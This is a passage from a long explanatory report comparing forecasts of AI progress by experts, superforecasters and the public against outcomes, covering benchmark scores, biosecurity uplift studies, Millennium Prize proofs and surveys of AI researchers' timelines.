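| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $7.50 | $3.50 | $4.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

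The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both hydrogen and carbon capture. Their hydrogen forecast was $4 too low, compared with $3 for the superforecasters. They expected 60 times as much carbon capture as occurred, and the superforecasters expected 32 times as much.

Someone who knew nothing about either field could have matched the experts' record against the superforecasters by moving all of the superforecasters' forecasts towards faster change. The adjusted forecasts would have beaten the originals on all four AI questions and lost to them on both climate questions. Specialists may tend to expect fast change in their chosen field, much as the people who led clinical trials were too optimistic about their own trials. Hadshar notes that the experts gave higher estimates than the superforecasters on most of the tournament's questions, and that the groups disagreed most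 about AI.

The climate results don't prove that the AI experts had no insight. The climate questions required different specialists, and AI researchers might understand their field's prospects better than climate researchers understand theirs. Both climate questions also depend on investment in new green industries, so they too may amount to one test, which would leave the experts with one win and one loss.

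Some other forecasts suggest that the experts had a more accurate picture of AI in 2022. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. The experts' median forecast for spending on the largest training run in 2024 was $60 million, and the superforecasters' was $35 million. Epoch estimates that spending on the largest run had already reached $60 million in 2023.

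The experts also expected faster improvement in the algorithms behind AI. Their range works out at 41% to 70% a year, compared with 23% to 58% for the superforecasters. Epoch's estimate is 62% to 347%. These comparisons again favour the experts, but Epoch's figures are estimates rather than settled outcomes. Because those figures show fast change, the experts could also have come closer to them just by tending to predict fast change, without knowing more than the superforecasters.

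The teams' summaries of their debates suggest that the difference came more from disagreement about which part of history to use as a guide than from a lack of technical facts. According to one team, members who expected advanced AI soon were extending the most recent trends, while others looked back on about 75 years of optimistic predictions that had failed. Several teams also wrote that AI had recently progressed faster than experts predicted, so at least some superforecasters had heard the main argument for higher forecasts and gave it less weight.

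### Who were the AI experts?

The experts' figures for AI may come from very few people. About 30 AI experts forecast catastrophic risk, but far fewer answered some of the more technical questions. Hadshar reports that nine experts forecast when a broadly capable AI system would appear. Five forecast when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. About 30 superforecasters answered each of these questions.

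The median of such a small group can change a lot when more people answer. On one question, forecasters estimated the chance that world economic output would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2100. In the tournament, five of the AI experts who later completed a follow-up survey gave a median of 25%. When 23 AI experts answered the same question in that survey, the median was 5%. The follow-up offered no reward for accuracy and involved no teamwork, which might explain part of the drop, but the superforecasters' median barely changed under the same conditions, from 2.75% among 34 people to 3% among 78.

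If the benchmark questions also had only a handful of AI experts, their lead could depend on who happened to answer.

Volunteers for a tournament about human extinction may also have unusual opinions. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, a public call for participants, asked people to register interest by answering questions about their views on existential risk. The organisers may have used these answers to recruit people with a range of opinions, but an AI researcher who expects the technology to develop slowly and harmlessly has less reason to spend months on such a project.

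Concern about AI does not seem to explain the experts' short-term forecasts, though. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These believers also overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk.

Participants' accuracy so far doesn't help much in deciding whose long-term views to trust. Across the 38 resolved questions, it had close to zero correlation with each of their estimates of various risks by 2100. AI advanced faster than expected and climate technology more slowly, so a general tendency to predict fast or slow progress would have helped on some questions and hurt on others.

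More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. For example, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists, and the five AI experts gave 9%. The institute has since set up a panel of experts who repeatedly forecast AI progress.

### When would AI match a team of virologists?

The AI experts in the tournament were forecasting progress in their own field. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute later asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate when AI systems would reach various abilities that might help someone cause an epidemic.

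One of these was to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The summary gives the same date for both groups:

| Group | When AI would reach the abilities in the survey |
|---|---|
| 46 biology and biosecurity experts | Not until 2030, with most experts expecting 2030 to 2040 |
| 22 superforecasters | Not until 2030 |
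| Outcome for the virology test | OpenAI's o3 model had matched a top team by April 2025 |

Participants had thought this ability was at least five years away, but the result came within months of the survey. The institute also thinks AI had probably reached another of the abilities, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

Unlike the AI experts, these biologists did no better than the superforecasters. Most had doctorates, and 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. They could judge better than almost anyone how hard the test was, but forecasting the date also requires knowing how quickly AI systems are improving, which training in virology doesn't teach. The biologists also did not clearly expect faster change than the superforecasters, perhaps because the progress was happening outside their field. However, a single shared date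 is too coarse to reveal a small difference between the groups.

The mistake about timing also affects the experts' risk forecasts. The median expert estimated a 0.3% annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. If AI matched the top team of virologists, the median estimate rose to 1.5%. A person who held both views would have to give AI at most a 20% chance of reaching that level, because 20% of 1.5% is 0.3%. Medians from a group need not be consistent in this way, but the 0.3% estimate clearly relied on AI being unlikely to reach that level in the near term. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

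### Predicting how much AI helps beginners

An AI system can do well on a test about experiments without being much help to a beginner in a laboratory. In 2025 Active Site, a non-profit that studies AI in biology, gave 153 beginners eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks used in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and that summer's AI models. Success meant completing the three most important tasks.

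Before the results came out, 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, give these medians:

| Group | Success with internet alone | Success with internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
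| Outcome | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. All three groups expected AI to help, but the trial found no significant effect.

The virologists made by far the largest errors, mostly because they overestimated how often beginners would succeed without AI, by 23 percentage points. Their medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. Although one would expect their experience to help on this subject, the virologists seem to have misjudged how hard the work is for someone without training, perhaps because they had done it for years themselves.

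Parry and colleagues warn that the groups were small, and none of their tests found a statistically significant difference between one group and the rest. They call the order of the groups robust because it held in more than 75% of random resamples of the data. That standard is lenient, since it allows the order to change in nearly a quarter of the resamples.

The list of the best forecasters is stronger evidence that the virologists were less accurate. Parry and colleagues scored everyone on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 people included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If all 77 forecasters had been equally good, there would have been a less than 2% chance that none of the 17 virologists made the list. The researchers acknowledge that the cut-off of 15 was arbitrary. All 12 questions were also about the same trial, so a virologist who misjudged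 the beginners' ability would have lost points on many of them.

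## Panel and survey forecasts of AI progress set against outcomes

The 2022 tournament recorded views of AI over only a few months. Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey in which experts, superforecasters and members of the American public answer the same questions about AI. The institute reports each group's median, so readers can compare a lay crowd's combined forecast with those of experts and superforecasters. Few other studies of AI forecasting offer this comparison.

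Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) recruited 339 experts for *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. They wanted the people policymakers would be most likely to consult, so they drew up lists of leading computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy researchers. Fewer than one in ten of the roughly 4,000 people on these lists took part, and those who did may be unusually interested in AI. Weighting the answers so that the panel resembled the original lists didn't change the main results, but weighting can't correct for unrecorded differences of opinion.

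Participants see recent figures and background information before they answer, and they earn more if their forecasts prove accurate. In the first three surveys, the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes per survey, the median expert 44 and the median member of the public 29. Differences between the groups may therefore reflect effort as well as knowledge. But carelessness probably doesn't explain the public's forecasts, because members of the public who had forecast well in other studies did not consistently expect more or less progress than those who had forecast badly.

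### LEAP's forecasts and the outcomes so far

The table covers forecasts that can already be compared with events. FrontierMath contains mathematics problems that might take a PhD student several days, and LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) contains difficult programming problems. The medians for both benchmarks come from Murphy and colleagues and from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

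The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the forecasts of "time horizons", a measure from the evaluation organisation METR. An 80% time horizon of three hours means an AI system succeeds 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three hours. The revenue forecast and several outcomes come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), by the writer Benjamin Todd.

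| Question | Median forecasts | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score by 2030 | Experts 75%, public 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
| Year the 80% time horizon reaches eight hours | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2037 | About six hours likely by the end of 2026, according to Todd |
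| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Year AI beats superforecasters on ForecastBench | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028, public 2033 | Rough parity by July 2026 |
| AI solves or helps solve a Millennium Prize Problem by the end of 2027 | Experts 10%, other groups similar | Proofs in September and November 2026 |

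The table may overstate how pessimistic forecasters are overall, because a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low before then, but not too high. For example, the experts' forecast that self-driving cars will provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips by 2030 could still turn out to be too optimistic.

The gap between experts and the public is clearest on FrontierMath. The experts' median forecast was at least 19 points too low, and the public's was at least 44 points too low. Only 23% of the experts gave a central forecast of 90% or more for 2030, a level AI passed about a year after the survey.

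On LiveCodeBench Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 matched the experts' forecast for 2030 almost as soon as they made it. But a reader of the institute's post pointed out that the test then had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and the experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 amounted to about two. Todd gives a higher score of 53% by the end of 2025, which would be eight of the 15. With so few problems, luck can change a system's score by many percentage points. The question also counts the best score by any system, so lucky results can only raise the outcome.

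The experts' two forecasts of METR's time horizon imply very different rates of growth. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours by December implies a doubling about every seven months, but they did not expect it to reach eight hours until 2030, which implies a doubling only about every three years after December. The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling every 10 to 20 months after 2026, and the public's imply one every seven or eight years. Unless the experts' mismatch comes only from using medians, many of them seem to have expected rapid progress to slow sharply, or to have answered more cautiously when asked to name a year. Three days before the survey closed, METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours for an Anthropic model, so most of the growth that the experts expected by December had already happened.

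One apparent underestimate has a different cause, a starting figure that was too low. According to Todd, most panellists expected AI to assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the true figure was 5.7%. But the organisers had told them that the figure for November 2024 was 2%, and a later version of the same research put it at about 4.1%. If the 5.7% comes from a comparable measure, AI use grew by about 40%, while the panellists had expected it to double, so they overestimated growth.

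### When would AI match superforecasters?

Superforecasters themselves came closest to predicting when AI would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. They are arguably the domain experts here, since the subject is forecasting. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), many of those who predicted an early date didn't think the milestone would mean much. They noted that AI systems get many attempts, that many questions involve data such as weather and share prices, and that the benchmark's superforecaster forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters' earlier date may therefore reflect their knowledge of the benchmark as much as their confidence in AI.

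In February 2026, superforecasters were almost 50% more accurate than the best AI system on questions taken from prediction platforms, but by July the Forecasting Research Institute ranked one AI system above them on those questions. Over the whole benchmark, chance could easily explain the remaining difference between that system and the superforecasters.

LEAP's question is when AI will beat the superforecasters, so matching them does not settle it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that the test leaves out discussion and updating, which are central to how superforecasters work. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the answer. But the Forecasting Research Institute itself accepts that comparisons with forecasts from 2024 become less reliable over time.

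### The Millennium Prize Problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous mathematical problems. By the summer of 2025, mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture. In August and September of that year, LEAP's organisers asked 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public for the probability that AI would solve another or substantially help to solve it. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' medians as 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040.

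The other groups gave similar answers, even though few subjects are more technical than research mathematics. The question was mainly about how fast AI would improve, so nobody had to understand the problems to answer it. The experts disagreed among themselves far more than the groups disagreed with one another. A quarter of the experts gave at least a 50% chance by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less.

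The medians for the first two dates are also close to a simple baseline that ignores AI. If people solve one Millennium problem every 25 years on average, the chance of at least one solution is about 9% by the end of 2027, 19% by 2030 and 46% by 2040. The panellists may have reached similar numbers in other ways, but their combined near-term forecast contained little information beyond the historical rate.

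Both proofs came well before the first deadline. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that its system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by showing that the equations for fluid flow can "blow up". According to The Brighter Side of News' *Can AI solve a Millennium Prize problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents worked on it for some 88 hours, and OpenAI also released a computer-checkable version of the proof. On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that AI helped to find the proof and that specialists in computer-checked mathematics certified it.

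### Does the question resolve on the proof or the prize?

Under LEAP's rules, the answer is Yes only if there are "credible reports" from the Clay Institute that AI, or people with substantial help from AI, found a solution. The rules do not mention the award of the prize. If people found the solution with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI-assisted part is original, important and unlikely to have been possible without AI.

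Under its prize rules, the Clay Institute will not recognize a solution until the proof has appeared in a suitable publication, two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it. A special committee then examines any solution that the institute considers worth detailed study, according to Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026). Even if the Navier–Stokes proof had met the publication rule on the day OpenAI announced it, the two years would end in September 2028. If LEAP's question requires the institute's formal acceptance, the answer for 2027 will be No despite both proofs.

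The institute has already issued statements about each proof, in the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) in September and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) in December. LEAP's organisers could in principle accept an early statement as a credible report, because their rules don't explicitly require the two-year wait. The choice would reverse the ranking of the forecasters:

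| Forecaster | Probability for 2027 | Brier score if the proofs count | Brier score if formal acceptance is required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert | 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| Todd | 7% | 0.86 | 0.005 |
| Dan Mayland, a superforecaster | 2% | 0.96 | 0.0004 |
| Someone confident of an early proof (invented) | 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

Mayland, who also helped write up LEAP's results, explains his forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He read "solved" as requiring the Clay Institute's approval under its own rules. For the question to resolve Yes by the end of 2027, a proof would have to be published by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey, so he put the chance close to zero. For 2030 he gave 40%, about twice the median forecast of either the experts or the superforecasters.

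His reading can't explain most of the low forecasts. Anyone who applied the two-year rule as he did would have given 2027 almost no chance, but at least half of the experts gave it 10% or more. These experts were probably thinking mainly about when a proof would appear, and they still thought one unlikely. Their forecasts could get an excellent score under the strict reading even though they were badly wrong about AI.

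### The reasons for the low forecasts

The panellists' written explanations support this. Some who gave low forecasts cited the two-year rule, and others pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Mayland thought even that rate was misleading, because the problems were already about a century old on average when the prize began to attract attention to them. But a rate based on human mathematicians is little help in predicting what happens when a new kind of problem-solver arrives.

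Other low forecasters argued that AI's success in the International Mathematical Olympiad was weak evidence, because contest problems can be solved in an afternoon with known techniques. Todd similarly thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. He calls his 7% forecast "woefully off".

The most technical argument was that current types of AI system could not do creative mathematics at all. One expert wrote that they could get new results with known methods, but only ones that leading mathematicians would find very easy. Some panellists thought that a solution would require a completely new AI design. OpenAI used an unreleased model, so outsiders can't fully judge how much its design had changed. But those who doubted that AI could soon do original work at this level were wrong.

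Many forecasters who gave high estimates relied on a news report. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said his company and a team of mathematicians were within a year or a year and a half of solving one of the problems. Journalists later identified it as Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it about 20 months after his statement. Mayland says Hassabis's statement influenced his forecast more than anything else, and that he had to decide whether Hassabis was exaggerating.

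One forecaster with a low estimate instead cited the president of the Clay Institute, who said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious on these problems. By September 2026 the institute's president, Martin Bridson, was calling it an exciting time for mathematics, according to Infobae. Knowing how hard the problems were did not show how quickly AI was improving, as was also true for the biologists who misjudged when AI would pass a test in their field. Developers had better information about AI's progress, but they also had reasons to promote their products.

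A single event can't show that 10% was the wrong probability, since events given a 10% chance should happen about one time in ten. But AI solved two of the problems within 15 months of the survey and reached the FrontierMath score that most panellists thought was years away. These results suggest that all three groups shared a bias, though they are not independent tests because they partly reflect the same rapid improvement in mathematical AI.

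### A survey that came closer

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast several measures of AI progress for the end of that year. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers from 421 people, most of whom had heard about the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. About 73% said they had some professional or academic experience of AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. The respondents were unusually confident of rapid progress, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

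The survey's other benchmarks cover machine-learning research (RE-Bench), repairs to real software (SWE-bench Verified), hacking contests (Cybench) and everyday computer tasks (OSWorld). On RE-Bench, a score of 1 matches a human expert's performance. Two starting figures changed while the survey was open because OpenAI announced its o3 model. The last column shows how often respondents' 80% ranges contained the outcome.

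| Measure | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome | Ranges containing the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55%, then 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
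| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, the respondents' ranges contained the outcome about 81% of the time on average, much more often than the British experts' ranges did for COVID-19 in 2020. But fewer than half of the respondents gave ranges, and those who did may have been more careful than the rest.

The FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect partly by luck, because errors in opposite directions offset each other. The median was about 30% too low among people who answered before o3's release and about 10% too high among those who answered afterwards. The RE-Bench result is uncertain because it comes from one AI system on five of the seven tasks. Other systems might have scored higher, which would mean the forecast was too low.

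Respondents underestimated progress on Cybench. Some did not extend the recent trend, and others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because an AI system that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, respondents overestimated progress. Some reasoned that scores usually climb quickly towards the maximum once they start to rise, but the scores stopped at about 81%.

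The respondents did no better than chance on three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for its models. They gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act independently and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so their average Brier score was 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% each time. Epoch AI thinks the respondents particularly underestimated how much AI could help people without expertise in biology.

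### Knowledge, a short horizon or a visible trend?

AI Digest's respondents did better on FrontierMath than LEAP's panellists, but their one-year horizon doesn't fully explain why. In August 2025, Todd forecast for LEAP that the best score would reach 32% by the end of 2026, and he says he was more optimistic than most. AI Digest's respondents had predicted 40% by the end of 2025, with less information about recent progress. An error in the expected rate of progress has more time to grow when the deadline is distant, but LEAP's experts also made large errors over short periods, as on LiveCodeBench Pro.

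Knowledge of AI may have helped the respondents, but it is unclear how much, because no comparison group of laypeople or senior researchers answered the survey. Their general optimism about AI could also have improved their scores in a year of rapid progress, even if they knew little about the particular benchmarks. But respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 did no better than those who expected them later. The respondents also overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified and public concern, so they did not simply predict fast change and happen to be right.

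A visible trend helps only if people know where it starts and whether it will continue. On revenue, respondents had some knowledge, a short horizon and a clear trend, but their median forecast was only about half the actual figure. They started from a months-old figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. If they had applied the growth implied by their median to the correct figure, they would have predicted about $22 billion, closing around 40% of the gap. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, when many respondents had expected it to double or triple.

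Several of these forecasts started from outdated figures. LEAP gave its panellists a figure for AI use at work that was half what later research found, and METR's record time horizon more than doubled during a three-week survey. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey based their forecasts on the SWE-bench score from before o3. In such a fast-changing field, part of an expert's advantage may be knowing the current state of AI rather than having a better theory of what comes next. People inside AI companies know about unreleased systems that even well-informed outsiders have not seen.

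Todd identifies two further problems with extending a trend. In early 2025, it was unclear whether progress would continue at the faster rate that had begun in 2024 or return to the earlier one, so he often chose a forecast halfway between the two. He also treated a rise from 2% to 4% as a small gain of two points. On the scale he now thinks fits AI progress better, it is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%. Choosing such a scale takes some knowledge of how benchmark scores usually change, but not the ability to solve the benchmark's problems.

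### Which group did best?

In October 2026, Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most over the previous 18 months, while AI experts had done better but were still too cautious. He thought company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. By his estimate, what they expected within six months generally took six to 18 months.

Todd is not a neutral judge, because he is a LEAP panellist and argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030. He admits his own forecasts were often too low and that he was far off about the Millennium problems. His comparison is also informal, and the company leaders chose which predictions to make in public instead of answering the same questions as everyone else.

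LEAP's medians support only part of Todd's ranking. The public expected slower progress than the experts on FrontierMath, time horizons and ForecastBench, but not on the Millennium problems. The superforecasters did not consistently expect slower progress than the experts. They gave almost the same probability for a Millennium solution by 2030, a slightly longer time horizon for the end of 2026 and an earlier date for ForecastBench. Their low position in his ranking fits the 2022 tournament better than these later surveys.

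The Forecasting Research Institute plans to score LEAP's participants and test whether accurate short-term forecasters hold different long-term views, but it does not appear to have published any scores yet. Anyone making a formal comparison would need to include the many questions on which progress may prove slower than expected, and decide how to treat the Millennium problems.

The forecasts of experts and superforecasters have moved closer together. In spring 2026, the institute repeated a question about AI's impact on society by 2040. On its scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who had also answered in 2025, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's rose only from 7.18 to 7.25.

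## Asking for dates of AI milestones

Surveys about AI often ask when something will happen, and the answer that gets the most attention is the year machines will be able to do everything people can. That year has not come, so nobody can yet say who forecast it best. Some smaller milestones have been reached, but forecasts of dates are harder to score fairly than forecasts of test results.

### Long tails, vague milestones and early arrivals

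When people estimate when an AI milestone will arrive, their answers stretch much further toward late dates than early ones, because a milestone can't arrive before today but could arrive centuries from now. A 2023 survey asked some AI researchers how many years it would take until there was a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 70 years, but a few enormous answers raised the mean to about 784,000 years (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

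One person's forecast can also be lopsided, with the single most likely year earlier than the median. The median is the year by which the person thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, describes the course of events its team considered most likely, and Todd notes that this was earlier than the team's median. Anyone who scores the scenario as a set of medians will overestimate how fast the team expected progress to be.

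Many milestones also require judgement about whether anyone has reached them. The 2023 survey asked when tasks would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do them within a year if it chose to. A public demonstration proves that a task is feasible, but without one it is hard to tell, because perhaps no laboratory has tried.

Even with perfect definitions, milestones that come early get scored first. Suppose that in 2020 forecasters predicted that each of ten milestones would arrive in 2030, and that they actually arrive in 2022, 2024, 2026, 2027, 2029, 2031, 2033, 2034, 2036 and 2038. The average is exactly 2030, with five early and five late, so the forecasters have no bias. But anyone who checks the forecasts before 2038 will find one:

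| Checked at the end of | Milestones reached | Average forecast for those milestones |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 | 6 years too late |
| 2030 | 5 | 4.4 years too late |
| 2034 | 8 | 1.8 years too late |
| 2038 | 10 | Exactly right |

As of 2026, the forecasters' dates look far too late in all three scored forecasts. The evidence against this conclusion comes from the seven milestones that haven't happened yet.

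The remedy is to pick a date and count every milestone, whether or not it has arrived by then. This requires forecasters to give probabilities as well as a single year. If they had given each milestone a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2026, three out of ten arriving would match their forecasts. A milestone that hasn't arrived can also be given an interim log score of ln(1 − F), where F is the probability the forecaster gave to its arriving by today. Someone who said 40% scores −0.51 and someone who said 10% scores −0.11, so the more cautious forecaster gets some credit for each year the milestone doesn't arrive.

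### Old predictions of human-level AI

Until an AI milestone arrives, the only predictions of its date that can be proved wrong are those that were too early. Some teams in the 2022 tournament cited 75 years of failed predictions about AI as a reason for doubt, but that record would look much the same whether the remaining predictions turn out to be too early, too late or about right.

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 public predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, and people have often cited this as evidence that AI researchers have no special knowledge of the timing.

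AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, later checked the data and found that the comparison rested on a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The column they thought identified experts recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, with an appeal to expert authority as one of the options. When AI Impacts sorted people by occupation, the groups did differ. Researchers working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers, and people outside the field tended to expect it later.

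The corrected data still can't show whether experts were more accurate. The data are also a poor sample of opinion, because someone who expects human-level AI in 20 years has more reason to publish a prediction than someone who expects it in 200.

### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts has tried to avoid this problem by inviting researchers who published at leading AI conferences, whatever their views. It has run nearly the same survey four times. The table gives the year in which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance. The numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most of the dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The dates for the latest survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

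| Survey | Respondents | Machines better and cheaper at every task | Machines better and cheaper in every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for AI being able to do every task barely changed over six years, then moved 13 years earlier in about a year, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year. A small change in the expected speed of progress moves a distant date by many years, so the 13-year shift doesn't mean researchers had completely changed their minds about AI.

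The surveys are better than most at reaching people without strong opinions. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, that respondents were paid, and that about 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. But only 15% of those invited took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. Researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond, and they expected machines to match people at every task 11 years sooner than the others did. A complete sample would therefore probably have given a slightly earlier date.

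The missing people may also include some of the best informed. Portfolio reports that the 2024 survey probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences the survey draws its invitees from. These researchers are the most likely to have seen unreleased systems.

### Which milestones came early?

The forecasts were most clearly wrong about mathematics. In 2023 the researchers expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or until about 2050. Todd reports a median of about 2054 in the December 2024 survey. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, 21 months after that survey.

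The researchers' forecast was also much too late for a less demanding milestone. In 2023 they expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems worthy of today's top mathematics journals. Todd reports that by October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems besides Navier–Stokes. Some of those results would surely meet the journals' standard, although peer review is so slow that few journals can have confirmed this yet.

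These forecasts are hard to reconcile with the researchers' other answers. Solving old mathematical problems is a task, so a machine that is better than people at every task must be able to do it. But the researchers' forecast in the 2024 survey was 2042 for every task and 2054 for this one. The comparable gap in 2023 was about three years. Different people answered the two questions, which can produce small inconsistencies, but that alone can't explain a 12-year gap. More likely, the researchers considered overall progress when answering the general question and the difficulty of the problems when answering the specific one.

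LEAP's experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium problem by 2040, so their median date was at least 14 years earlier than the AI researchers'. The milestone in their question was easier to reach because AI only had to help, and they answered about nine months later. Both groups still predicted dates that were far too late, but the size of the error depends heavily on which experts one asks and how.

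If a median forecast of 30 years was unbiased and the chance of arrival was the same every year, the milestone had about a 4% chance of arriving within 21 months. The survey covers dozens of milestones, so one or two could arrive that early by luck, and people would notice those first. The two mathematical milestones are therefore not enough to show that the researchers expected slow progress in general, especially since they are closely related.

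The researchers' record on other milestones is more mixed. In 2016 they expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, drive trucks by 2027, work in retail sales by 2031, write a bestseller by 2049 and perform surgery by 2053. Language models could write good school essays years before 2026, but the other dates have not yet passed. In 2023 the researchers expected robots to be able to wire a new house in 17 years, which may prove too early. Most of the milestones reached early involve text, code or mathematics, while many of those not yet reached require physical work. A fair score of the forecasts would have to include both groups.

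Three more milestones will soon allow a better test. In 2023, the combined forecast gave AI at least a 50% chance of reaching each of them by 2028. They are building a payment website from scratch, downloading and fine-tuning a language model without help, and writing a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. Coding agents have probably already reached the first two, while whether a song meets the third depends on the listener.

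### Does "every task" mean the same as "every job"?

The surveys' largest disagreement is between answers to two differently worded questions, rather than between groups of people. Grace and her colleagues defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point at which machines working without help can do every task better and more cheaply than people. "Full automation of labor" means that machines could do the same for every occupation. Because occupations consist of tasks, machines that reach the first milestone should also have reached the second or be close to it. In the 2023 survey, however, respondents placed full automation 69 years after high-level machine intelligence. In the 2024 survey, the gap was 56 years.

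Random assignment decided who saw which question, so the gap can't come from surveying different kinds of people. Grace and colleagues don't know what causes it but suggest several possibilities:

- People who got the question about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they expected machines to take over last. Thinking of difficult cases may have made them more cautious.
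- Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- Respondents may have associated occupations, but not tasks, with physical work.
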